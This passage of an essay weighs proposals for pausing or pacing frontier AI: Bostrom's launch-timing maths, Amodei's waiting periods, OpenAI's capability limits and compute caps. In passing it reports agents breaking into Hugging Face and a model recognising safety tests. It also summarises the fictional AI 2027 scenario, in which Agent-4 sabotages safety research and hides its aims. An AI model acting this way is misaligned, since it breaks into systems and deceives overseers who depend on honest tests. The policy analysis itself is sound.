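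Another commenter thought that a pause two or three years before AI could take over would probably help, but that one only six months or a year before might do harm. Such a pause would probably stop only the largest training runs, while researchers kept finding better algorithms. With AI already so close to being able to take over, a better algorithm might be enough to get it there. This is a serious objection to a threshold pause that covers only training, but a pause that also stopped AI research would largely avoid it.

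A short lead, however, is a reason to pause later. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers a leading company that has to rely on its own lead and could stop at the point where it might not be able to control smarter AI. It argues that the total risk is probably lower if the company instead accepts some danger of losing control at that stage and saves its time for making the later handover to AI safe. It acknowledges that going so far before pausing probably involves a substantial risk of an AI takeover.

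Carlsmith thinks restraint should work in stages rather than rely on a single moment. Developers would have to meet a safety standard before each new level of capability, and regulators would weigh the costs and benefits of continuing each time. This is close to the series of small steps that Piper preferred. Others in 2026 want to prevent the sudden acceleration without stopping at all. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, most people who signed a recent letter on pacing had this in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, interviewed in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, would similarly forbid rapid intelligence explosions but let progress continue at something like its historical pace.

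For anyone who does want a full stop, whether a pause at the threshold differs much from an early one now depends on the size of the safety margin. In 2023, advocates of a surgical pause told Alexander's readers to be very cautious about where the danger began, but could still reasonably think it was years away. Frontier companies now expect to fully automate their research as early as 2027, so a company that wanted a year's margin would have to stop immediately.

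## The case for reaching human-level AI first and then holding back

A developer that stops just short of the threshold has to guess where the threshold is. It could instead build human-level AI, keep the finished system in the laboratory and make it safer there before using it widely. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) makes a mathematical case for a plan of this kind, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) is one of the best-known books on the dangers of advanced AI, still thinks that building superintelligence could kill everyone. He argues that the risk may be worth taking, and that a pause would do the most good at the very end of development.

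The harbour is artificial general intelligence (AGI), his term for roughly human-level AI, though he deliberately leaves the line between AGI and superintelligence vague. Berthing, which he also calls launching, means scaling the system up and putting it into general use. After reaching AGI and before launching it, researchers would study the system and might still raise its capabilities slowly, so his pause is somewhat looser than a complete stop.

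Critics of the AI companies often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom compares it instead to risky heart surgery on a patient who may die during the operation but will certainly die before long without it. About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure.

Bostrom's calculations count only the interests of people alive today, an approach philosophers call a person-affecting view. They therefore treat human extinction as just the deaths of about eight billion people. This restriction has a large effect on the results. In 2003 Bostrom himself showed that when future generations count, even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

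### Launching now or never

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that without it, people alive today will live another 40 years on average, roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. He also assumes that a safe superintelligence would end ageing, giving everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

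Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then gives each person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, so it raises life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The general rule allows for different death rates and for changes in the quality of life. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before AGI (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the value of a year of life before and after. Someone who faces a constant death rate *m* lives another 1/*m* years on average, so never launching is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better if

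*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

If life after AGI were twice as good as life now, the limit would rise to 98.6 per cent. But the limit is this high mostly because of the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those lives were also twice as good.

### How long to wait

In practice developers can also launch later, after more safety work, so Bostrom adds a risk of catastrophe, *P*, that falls as researchers make progress. He then looks for the launch date that gives people alive today the most expected years of life.

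A short extra wait raises the chance of a successful launch at the rate at which *P* is falling, written −*P*′. It also has a cost. A fraction *m*₀ of the population dies each year, and each person who dies loses a chance of 1 − *P* of living the long life. People are at least alive during the wait, and one year of ordinary life is worth 1/1,400 of the long life, which is *m*₁. The best moment to launch comes when the gain has fallen to the level of the cost:

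−*P*′ = *m*₀(1 − *P*) − *m*₁

If the risk falls at a constant proportional rate *s*, then −*P*′ equals *sP*, and the equation becomes

*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *s*)

The right-hand side doesn't contain the starting risk, so developers should launch at the same level of risk wherever they begin. A higher starting risk means they wait longer to reach that level.

Suppose the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, which makes *s* about 0.69. Under Bostrom's formula, developers would launch after about 2.6 years, when the risk has fallen to 3.4 per cent. Expected remaining life would be about 1,270 years, compared with 1,120 for an immediate launch. If the risk halved every two months instead, *s* would be about 4.2, and developers would launch after about ten months, at a risk of 0.6 per cent. Bostrom does not report these results himself, although his table also gives the 2.6-year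 wait.

Bostrom works out the best wait for many combinations of starting risk and speed of progress, including these:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
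| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When safety progress is very fast, the best wait is short because the work is soon done. When progress is very slow, the best wait is often short too, because people would die during a longer wait that added little safety. The best wait is longest when the starting risk is high and safety progress is neither very fast nor very slow.

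Bostrom then makes the calculation more realistic. He discounts future years by 3 per cent a year and assumes that life after AGI is twice as good as life now. He also assumes that extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. He concludes that such changes move the answers in predictable directions without changing the basic result.

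When safety work goes quickly, the best wait varies little between versions of the calculation. With a starting risk of 20 per cent that halves every year, it stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years. The best wait varies much more when safety work goes slowly. With a starting risk of 50 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the basic calculation favours an immediate launch. Adding discounting changes the answer to a wait of 29 years, adding better lives after AGI changes it back to an immediate launch, and adding the lower value of extra years changes it to 4.4 years. The best wait then depends almost entirely on how people value their own distant future.

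### A burst of safety progress after AGI

So far the calculation says nothing special about pausing late. The argument for that comes from a further assumption, that safety research speeds up sharply once AGI exists. Until then, researchers can study only weaker systems and don't know which design will finally work. Afterwards they can run experiments on the real system and use its abilities in their own work. Bostrom expects the easiest problems to run out quickly, so he divides the time after AGI into four phases:

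- very fast progress for 0.3 years (about three and a half months), when risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year;
- fast progress for another year, at 25 per cent a year;
- medium progress for five years, at 5 or 10 per cent a year;
- very slow progress from then on, at 2 per cent a year.

The launch date is now the date AGI is reached plus a pause that developers choose. The table gives the best pause if AGI is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The starting risk is today's risk, so safety work has already reduced it by the time a distant AGI arrives.

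| Years until AGI | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years |
| 5 | 3.6 months | 9.4 months | 1.3 years | 2.2 years |
| 10 | 1.2 months | 3.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 20 | launch at once | 3.6 months | 11.1 months | 1.3 years |

In another version, developers can also choose how fast to reach AGI. If AGI is five years away by default and the starting risk is 20 or 50 per cent, people alive today do best if developers build it immediately and launch it 1.3 years from now. That is 3.7 years earlier than if AGI arrived on schedule and launched without a pause. The fast phases can't begin until AGI exists, so reaching it sooner brings them forward. Bostrom doubts that anyone could change the arrival date of AGI much, and thinks small changes in the pause would matter more.

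His last version adds safety tests. The finished system's risk of causing a catastrophe is unknown, but equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 per cent. Researchers test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another 20 per cent, and its chance of failing each test equals its risk at the time. A system with a 20 per cent risk would therefore pass four times out of five. Such tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

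With tests, developers can launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, instead of fixing a launch date in advance. When AGI is five years away and risk falls by 5 per cent a year until then, this lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 per cent. The overall benefit is small, at most 3.6 per cent in any of Bostrom's eight scenarios, which he attributes partly to having made the tests infrequent and insensitive. At the rates he assumes, researchers would run only two in the first 1.3 years. He adds that tests are worth having only if decision-makers let the results change their decision. The tests also have to measure the system's real behaviour, and a system that recognises a test, as GPT-6 Astra could about half the time, might pass it while being dangerous.

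### How much depends on the burst

Bostrom gives reasons to expect a burst of safety progress after AGI, but he did not measure one. Without that burst, his case for a late pause mostly disappears. If risk kept falling by 5 per cent a year after AGI, developers following the basic formula would launch as soon as the risk was below about 32 per cent. At a 20 per cent risk, they would not pause at all.

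The length of the pause also depends on how long Bostrom assumes each phase lasts. Many of the best pauses in the table are exactly 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which is when the very fast, fast and medium phases end. In those cases developers wait until progress slows down. Had he assumed that the fast phase lasted three years, many of the answers would probably have been about three years too. The useful conclusion is that developers should keep working while the risk is still falling quickly. Researchers would have to find out from the system itself when that stops.

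The burst also reduces the risk by less than one might expect. At the assumed rates, the very fast phase removes about 30 per cent of the risk, and the two fast phases together remove a little under half. So if AGI arrived today with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, developers who followed this plan would pause for 1.3 years and then launch with a risk of about 26 per cent.

The argument for reaching AGI sooner also assumes that preparation wouldn't help researchers reduce the risk faster once they have the system. In Bostrom's calculation, researchers who skip five years of preparation lose the progress they would have made in those years, but the risk then falls at the same proportional rate as it would have with preparation. Better-prepared researchers might learn much more from the finished system, because they would have better ways of inspecting it and a clearer idea of what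 to look for. If so, hurrying would do more harm than the calculation implies.

Bostrom also assumes that a finished system can cause a catastrophe only when developers launch it, which leaves out the danger of keeping it in the laboratory. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. He allows for the world becoming more dangerous around the time of AGI, such as when specialised AI helps people make biological weapons, by doubling the ordinary death rate. With AGI five years away and a starting risk of 80 per cent, this shortens the best pause from 2.2 years to 1.3.

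Better medicine would lengthen the best pause. If people stopped dying of old age before the launch, the best pause in the same scenario with a starting risk of 50 per cent would grow from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimated how likely this was. Bostrom told another reader that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay superintelligence, but that it had been slow so far. He thought AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and counted this as another reason to pause as late as possible.

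### Future generations and consent

Counting only people alive today drew the most criticism. Oddly, it implies that a given chance of killing everyone is no worse than certainly killing the same share of people. Bostrom says in a footnote that his *x* can stand for either. One reader pointed out that the 97 per cent limit would then also permit killing 97 per cent of humanity so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years, because average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 42.

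Bostrom replied that he didn't mean the simple calculation to show that a 97 per cent risk was acceptable, and that his later versions include more considerations. He added that some people object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances, which would make the certain killing worse. The reader answered that the later versions had the same problem with smaller percentages, because anyone who cared even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain killing, whose survivors could have children, to an equal chance of extinction. Since almost everyone regards the certain killing as monstrous, the reader saw little use in calculating the best time to accept the gamble.

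This shows how much the results depend on leaving future people out, though not that every risk is unacceptable, since people accept small chances of disaster from many technologies. The same reader also tested the case where people alive today are willing to give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the worked example with a risk that halves every year, this fairly small concern for the future roughly triples the best wait, from 2.6 years to about 8.3, and cuts the risk of extinction at launch from 3.4 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

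Bostrom told his critics that he regards the person-affecting view as only one part of a more plausible ethics, and thinks it reasonable to study one part at a time. He added that governments rarely act for people who might live thousands of years from now, and spend far more on their present citizens than on preventing climate change or storing nuclear waste. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any. The critic's description better fits how most people think, and the difference matters a great deal when the risk is extinction.

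In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström accuses Bostrom of giving himself a way out when people object that rushing to AGI is reckless, because he can answer that he was only working out what follows from one ethical view. Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish this analysis now and leaving the one that includes future generations for later. The accusation is a little unfair, since Bostrom limits his paper to "existing people" in its subtitle and writes that his calculations don't support any particular policy by themselves. But his slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", has no such caveat, and a minister or company head who remembered only the slogan could easily take it as advice for everyone.

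Häggström also doubts that Bostrom's calculation captures what even people alive today want. It measures the length and quality of their lives, but people also care about other things, including what happens to humanity after they die. He expects that if someone offered ordinary people a thousand years of life in exchange for even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030, most would think the offer absurd. He points out that in some of Bostrom's cases an immediate launch is best even at a risk of 95 per cent, though in the basic calculation that happens only if safety work makes no progress.

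He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and thinks it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. People alive today would probably disagree about when to launch it. By Bostrom's account, an early launch suits people who are old, ill or poor, because they have less to lose and less time to wait, while young and comfortable people can wait longer. If governments gave extra weight to the worst off, as some philosophers think they should, the best launch date would usually be earlier.

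Other readers thought Bostrom had left out the worst outcomes. In his calculation, a failed launch kills people, but a small group could also use an obedient superintelligence to rule everyone else permanently, and some lives might be worse than death. A successful launch might give long lives only to those who could pay for them. Either possibility would lower the value of launching early, and the person-affecting view gives no reason to ignore either one.

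### How a pause could do harm

Bostrom's calculations treat the launch date as something a single decision-maker can set. He admits that nobody has such control, and that a clumsy attempt to pause could be worse than none. He lists ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire:

- People decide that an early pause was pointless and refuse to support a later one. If governments ignore the calls for a pause and no catastrophe follows, people stop listening to those who warned of it.
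- Governments write rules that add paperwork and slow useful products without reducing the real risks.
- Development moves to less careful companies and countries, or into secret programmes. If the rules exempt national security, it moves to the armed forces, where outsiders see less and a coup becomes easier.
- The campaign convinces governments that AI is strategically vital, so they compete harder. If they do sign an agreement, some cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict.
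- The economy shrinks and people become more hostile to one another. Some campaigners turn to violence, and AI companies close ranks and push safety researchers aside.
- The world stays exposed for longer to the dangers of existing AI, and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced.
- The authority that enforces the pause gains enough power to make society more totalitarian.
- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively when the pause ends. In an extreme case, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous models on ordinary home computers.
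- A short pause becomes permanent, and nobody ever gets the benefits.

He compares the last of these to a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps putting it off because the water is cold. People might choose to wait a little longer every time a launch date arrived. Competition between developers would probably prevent this, but a single dominant company or an international body might keep delaying.

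Bostrom gives no probabilities for the harms he lists, so the list can't show whether a pause would do more harm than good. He mentions in passing that even a failed campaign for a pause might bring more money for safety research and better preparation. Most of the harms could also follow from the late pause he prefers. Governments would have more reason to exempt their armed forces, or to cheat, once human-level AI existed.

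The harms depend a good deal on who imposes the pause. Bostrom finds a pause by the leading company alone relatively attractive, because it needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government ban could last longer but brings more of the dangers he lists, especially if it comes from a general political movement against AI. He thinks a government rule allowing AGI only once it met a safety standard would be better in theory but hard to write precisely. An international ban with good inspections could prevent a military race, but it carries the greatest risk of becoming permanent, since development could not continue anywhere else.

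The leading company may not have enough time for the pause that Bostrom's calculations favour. In early 2026 he put the leader's advantage at a few months and thought it unclear which company was ahead. A few months might cover the very fast phase of safety progress, but not the year of fast progress after it. To pause for longer, the leader would have to persuade its rivals to stop as well. If American and Chinese projects were level, Bostrom suggests that both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres stood idle.

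## Slowing down while AI speeds up AI research

A company with a lead of only a few months could also slow down throughout the takeoff instead of using up its lead in one pause. It would keep training better models, but limit how quickly each one could help build the next. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quoted, Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, compared pausing to stepping on a car's brakes, and this kind of pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least until someone can turn the engine off.

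Amodei is the best-known advocate of pacing. He made the general argument in his September essay and added specific rules in Part 2 on 30 November.

### Why Amodei would slow down but not stop

Amodei moved from biology to AI because he thought it would speed up medical research. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. A pause would postpone those cures, and he also fears it would let authoritarian governments build advanced AI first.

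Amodei thinks the risk of disaster from building AI isn't fixed, but depends on how carefully companies train, test and guard their models. He believes they can make it very small while they continue to build, but the attack on Hugging Face convinced him that they need more time to do this. He worries that within six to twelve months of his September essay, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

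His September plan had three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards while they waited for legislation, and wanted to keep advanced chips out of China. He hoped that slowing down would gain "an extra year or two" before models became critically dangerous.

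*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts the risks can be made very small but never argues for it. Mowshowitz agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but he doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for future ones. If he is right, an extra year or two of the same kind of work would not make superintelligence safe. Lifland also thinks making it safe would take many years.

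Mowshowitz also criticises what Amodei calls the "race to the top", in which Anthropic tries to show that careful practices are possible so that rivals competing for staff and customers copy them. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies often become interested in the same practices. But he admits that the strategy works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz therefore thinks Anthropic is drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence while setting them a safety standard that is still far too low.

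### How a waiting period works

Amodei's main new proposal in Part 2 is a required waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which it could not use that model to improve the capabilities of future ones. The period would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could make it much longer. He compares the rule to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

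Without such a rule, a company could use a new model to help build its successor within hours of finishing it. With a 60-day wait, at most six models a year could each help build the next. Researchers would also have two months to look for faults in a model before it influenced its successor, while they might still be able to stop it from passing on hidden goals.

The rule needs a clear starting point, because a company trains a model gradually and saves many versions, or checkpoints, along the way. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, November 2026) suggests that the company send an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each checkpoint's weights. The wait would start when the auditor received the fingerprint, and until it ended the company could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The period might begin at ten days and rise to 90, since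 some faults appear only when models work for a long time, remember earlier tasks or act in large groups.

A company might get around the rule by releasing many small improvements, each too minor to count as a new model. annawang's proposal would therefore compare every checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait, so that small gains could not add up unnoticed. The company would be allowed to keep training a checkpoint during the wait, because a ban would give it a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would pile up for it to use as soon as the wait ended.

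Amodei's version is looser because it would let staff use a new model for safety work immediately. This would give safety researchers a small head start over capabilities researchers, but someone would have to tell the two kinds of work apart. A tool that finds errors in training code, for example, could help with both, and a company under pressure would be tempted to label capabilities research as safety work.

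### How much time a waiting period buys

A 60-day wait before using each new model delays AI progress by less than 60 days per model, because the company continues its research with the previous model, which is usually only slightly weaker. Suppose the previous model lets a company do research at twice the speed of people working alone, and the new one would raise this to 2.2 times. In 60 days the company does 120 days' worth of research instead of 132. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 12 days' worth in about five and a half days. If the new model had raised the speed from two to four times, the delay would have been 30 days.

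These losses add up from one model to the next. A company that always uses models that are *w* days old works at the speed it would otherwise have reached *w* days earlier. If better models are speeding up its research by 0.5 per cent a day, a 14-day wait makes it about 7 per cent slower, and it loses about one day every fortnight. By the time research has doubled in speed, the company is about ten days behind. More generally, for short waits,

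total delay ≈ *w* × ln *S*

where *S* is the factor by which better models have sped up research by the time AI reaches a given level. Logarithms grow slowly, so a tenfold speed-up gives a delay of about 2.3 times the wait, and even a hundredfold speed-up gives only about 4.6 times. This simple rule leaves out much of AI research, including the computing power that experiments need, and it exaggerates the effect of long waits.

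More detailed estimates are similar in size. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate the delay to full automation of AI research and to top-expert-level AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to top-expert-level AI | Delay to superintelligence |
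|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days, for a 60-day wait |

Lifland calls his assumptions for the longer wait generous. That wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, whereas Amodei's rule would cover only significantly more capable models. Lifland's figures are also the middle of a very wide range. The two sets of estimates roughly agree, but both depend on the AI Futures Project's modelling, so neither independently confirms the other.

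Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the year or two he hopes for. Their longer wait produces 2.1 days of delay per day of waiting, compared with 2.6 for the shorter one. So to delay superintelligence by a year, companies would probably have to wait more than six months before using each new model. annawang mentions a rule about that strict from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. It would let companies do AI research only with models at least nine months old. Amodei's agency would have the power to lengthen the wait that far, though the companies would strongly oppose this.

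The estimates measure only delay, and a waiting period may be useful in other ways. Amodei argues that even 14 days would prevent the fastest version of the loop, in which each model immediately starts improving the next. The software developer Manton Reece agrees in *Today's AI safety posts* (2026) that the wait would limit the "recursive" part of recursive self-improvement. Lifland, who would rather pause first, still calls the 14-day wait "non-negligible" and thinks companies would benefit from practising it. He would extend the 60 to 90 days.

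### What Anthropic has done on its own

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic has not adopted the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, and no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

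Parekh (2026), in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff, including some of its most senior capabilities researchers, to alignment, security and safeguards. It has stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's estimate of two or three days is for the delay to dangerous capabilities, which stays small because research continues. The postponement is therefore worthwhile mainly for the security and alignment work that Anthropic finishes in the meantime.

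Häggström was nearly speechless at how short the 14-day wait was. He supposes that six more generations of Claude will pass before Anthropic loses the ability to stop its AI, and calculates that the waits would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He calls this an optimistic assumption, partly because all progress would have to stop during each wait. If Anthropic instead continued with a model that worked half as fast, it would lose seven days per generation, or 42 in all, close to Gould and Bostock's 37.

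He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. In his view, anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. Amodei could answer that Anthropic would soon lose its influence if it fell behind. But his own proposal gives some reason to try a longer wait alone. If a 60-day wait delays a company by only about two months on the way to fully automated AI research, a company with a lead of several months could wait that long and still be ahead.

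Amodei's critics in the industry mostly worry about who would control the rules. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, says Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also thinks rules for companies that can afford large legal teams would let the established ones write the rules and keep newcomers out.

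The first complaint has some force, since the American government's June order had already forced Anthropic to disable two of its models at short notice. Amodei wants the government to be able to block training and internal use as well as public releases, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. The second complaint is a weaker argument against waiting periods, because the rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. A newcomer would face no waiting period until it had nearly caught up.

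Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, had already disagreed with Amodei's September essay. Other critics pointed out that Google was not slowing down. Freedom Bunker counted four frontier models released in Google's Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November, and a Google employee had spoken in September of "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. A voluntary slowdown does little good if the companies that don't take part soon overtake those that do, which is largely why Amodei wants a law.

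### Limits on how capable AI may become

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They argue that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could not understand it. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable.

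They would also require companies to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first threshold, the main test would be whether people could still monitor what the models were doing, because models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

Reece thinks Amodei is mainly concerned with how fast AI advances, and OpenAI with how much smarter than people it becomes. A limit like OpenAI's would not slow a company still below it, but a company that reached the limit before the industry agreed to raise it would have to stop. The proposal could therefore lead to a late pause, though Altman and Brockman don't describe it as one.

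OpenAI proposes measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* words, if the model gave the *i*-th word a probability of *pᵢ* before seeing it, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing at random among four words. Better models have lower perplexity. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or parts of words, and companies divide text into tokens differently.

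This is one reason why companies' figures are hard to compare. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted this difficulty, and also that perplexity misses the gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore make a model much better at research without changing its perplexity. Outsiders also cannot check OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code. OpenAI would use other tests alongside perplexity, and these would have to detect most of the danger that perplexity misses.

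The proposal does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for companies that break the rules. It relies on agreement between companies, whereas Amodei wants legislation. Agreement may be hard to get. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, Altman took his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and OpenAI would probably find it difficult to get every frontier developer to accept one. Altman and Brockman complain that OpenAI makes major safety decisions, such as pausing some of its training in September, without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

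### Capping the computing power used for AI research

Amodei's plan would also let regulators block the training or use of a model that passed a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. To get approval, a developer would presumably have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough.

The AI Futures Project argues that safety cases are currently the wrong way to pace development, and thinks capping the computing power companies use for AI research is more promising. Lifland thinks the science of assessing risk is still so poor that any decision to block a model would rest on disputed judgements. For example, outside testers could not determine whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and a regulator with the same evidence would have had little basis for approving or blocking it. Lifland would give the government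 the power to block models anyway, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks and benefits of their own work.

Under a cap, regulators would limit how much of its computing power a company could use for AI research, leaving the rest for other uses such as serving customers. Once AI does most of the research, computing power determines how many AI researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do. Inspectors would need to measure how the company used its chips, which is easier than deciding whether a new kind of AI is safe.

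Unlike a waiting period, a cap on computing power also slows research done with the previous model. If a cap halved the speed of research throughout the takeoff, a year's progress would take two years. That is a delay of twelve months, compared with the four months Gould and Bostock give for a 60-day wait. But halving computing power would probably not halve the speed of research, because researchers would drop their least useful experiments first.

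Regulators would also have to keep lowering the cap. Scher and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, and at that rate a fixed cap would allow roughly nine times as much research of the same quality after two years. A company could also disguise research as work for customers, for instance by testing new training methods while improving a commercial product. Evaluators inside the company, whom both Amodei and Lifland support, would be more likely to notice this than inspectors who only counted chips.

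## Two detailed scenarios of a slowdown: AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, whose models underlie most estimates of what a waiting period would gain, has written two long scenarios that follow a slowdown step by step. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast with two endings, in one of which a company shuts down its best model in the middle of an intelligence explosion. *AI 2040* (July 2026) is a recommendation that describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence by ten years.

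Writing a scenario is a good way to find gaps in a plan, because authors have to decide who acts at each step, what those people know and how their rivals respond. Anyone who writes that two countries stop training AI, for example, has to explain how each would know that the other had stopped. A scenario is much worse at showing how likely a plan is to work. A convincing story with ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of going as written, has only about an 11 per cent chance of coming true.

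Kokotajlo and his colleagues compare forecasting superhuman AI in 2027 to forecasting a third world war. They thought the events of that year could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than in their scenario.

### A misaligned model and a vote

*AI 2027* follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. By September 2027, OpenBrain has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any person. The company runs 300,000 copies of it, which make about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. DeepCent is two months behind.

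OpenBrain's safety tests then suggest that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety research. It aims to design a successor that will follow Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to the previous model, Agent-3. Managers hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and stopping could let China take the lead.

In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. After a public outcry, the government sets up a committee of officials and company managers to oversee OpenBrain. Some researchers tell the committee there is a serious chance of an AI takeover, while others call the evidence inconclusive. The chief executive suggests adding more monitoring and carrying on at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to slow down.

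The two endings diverge after this vote. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues with Agent-4, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and humanity dies out. In the slowdown ending, superintelligence arrives in April 2028 and people survive.

### How OpenBrain spends its lead

OpenBrain first stops the copies of Agent-4 from communicating freely with one another and brings in dozens of outside safety researchers. The researchers question copies separately, find that their answers contradict one another, and work out what Agent-4 has been hiding. OpenBrain switches Agent-4 off and restarts Agent-3 only after this discovery.

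The replacement, Safer-1, is weaker. It speeds up AI research about 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, so AI still does most of the research throughout the slowdown. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but people can read its reasoning and would notice if it started to plot. OpenBrain gives up some speed to return to a model it can supervise, which is much less than a full pause.

OpenBrain loses its two-month lead by slowing down. It spends October training a weaker model than the one it had in September, and DeepCent catches up by December. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned too, but it can't slow down without falling behind, so it adopts a quick fix that doesn't work. OpenBrain's unilateral slowdown therefore makes only its own model safer.

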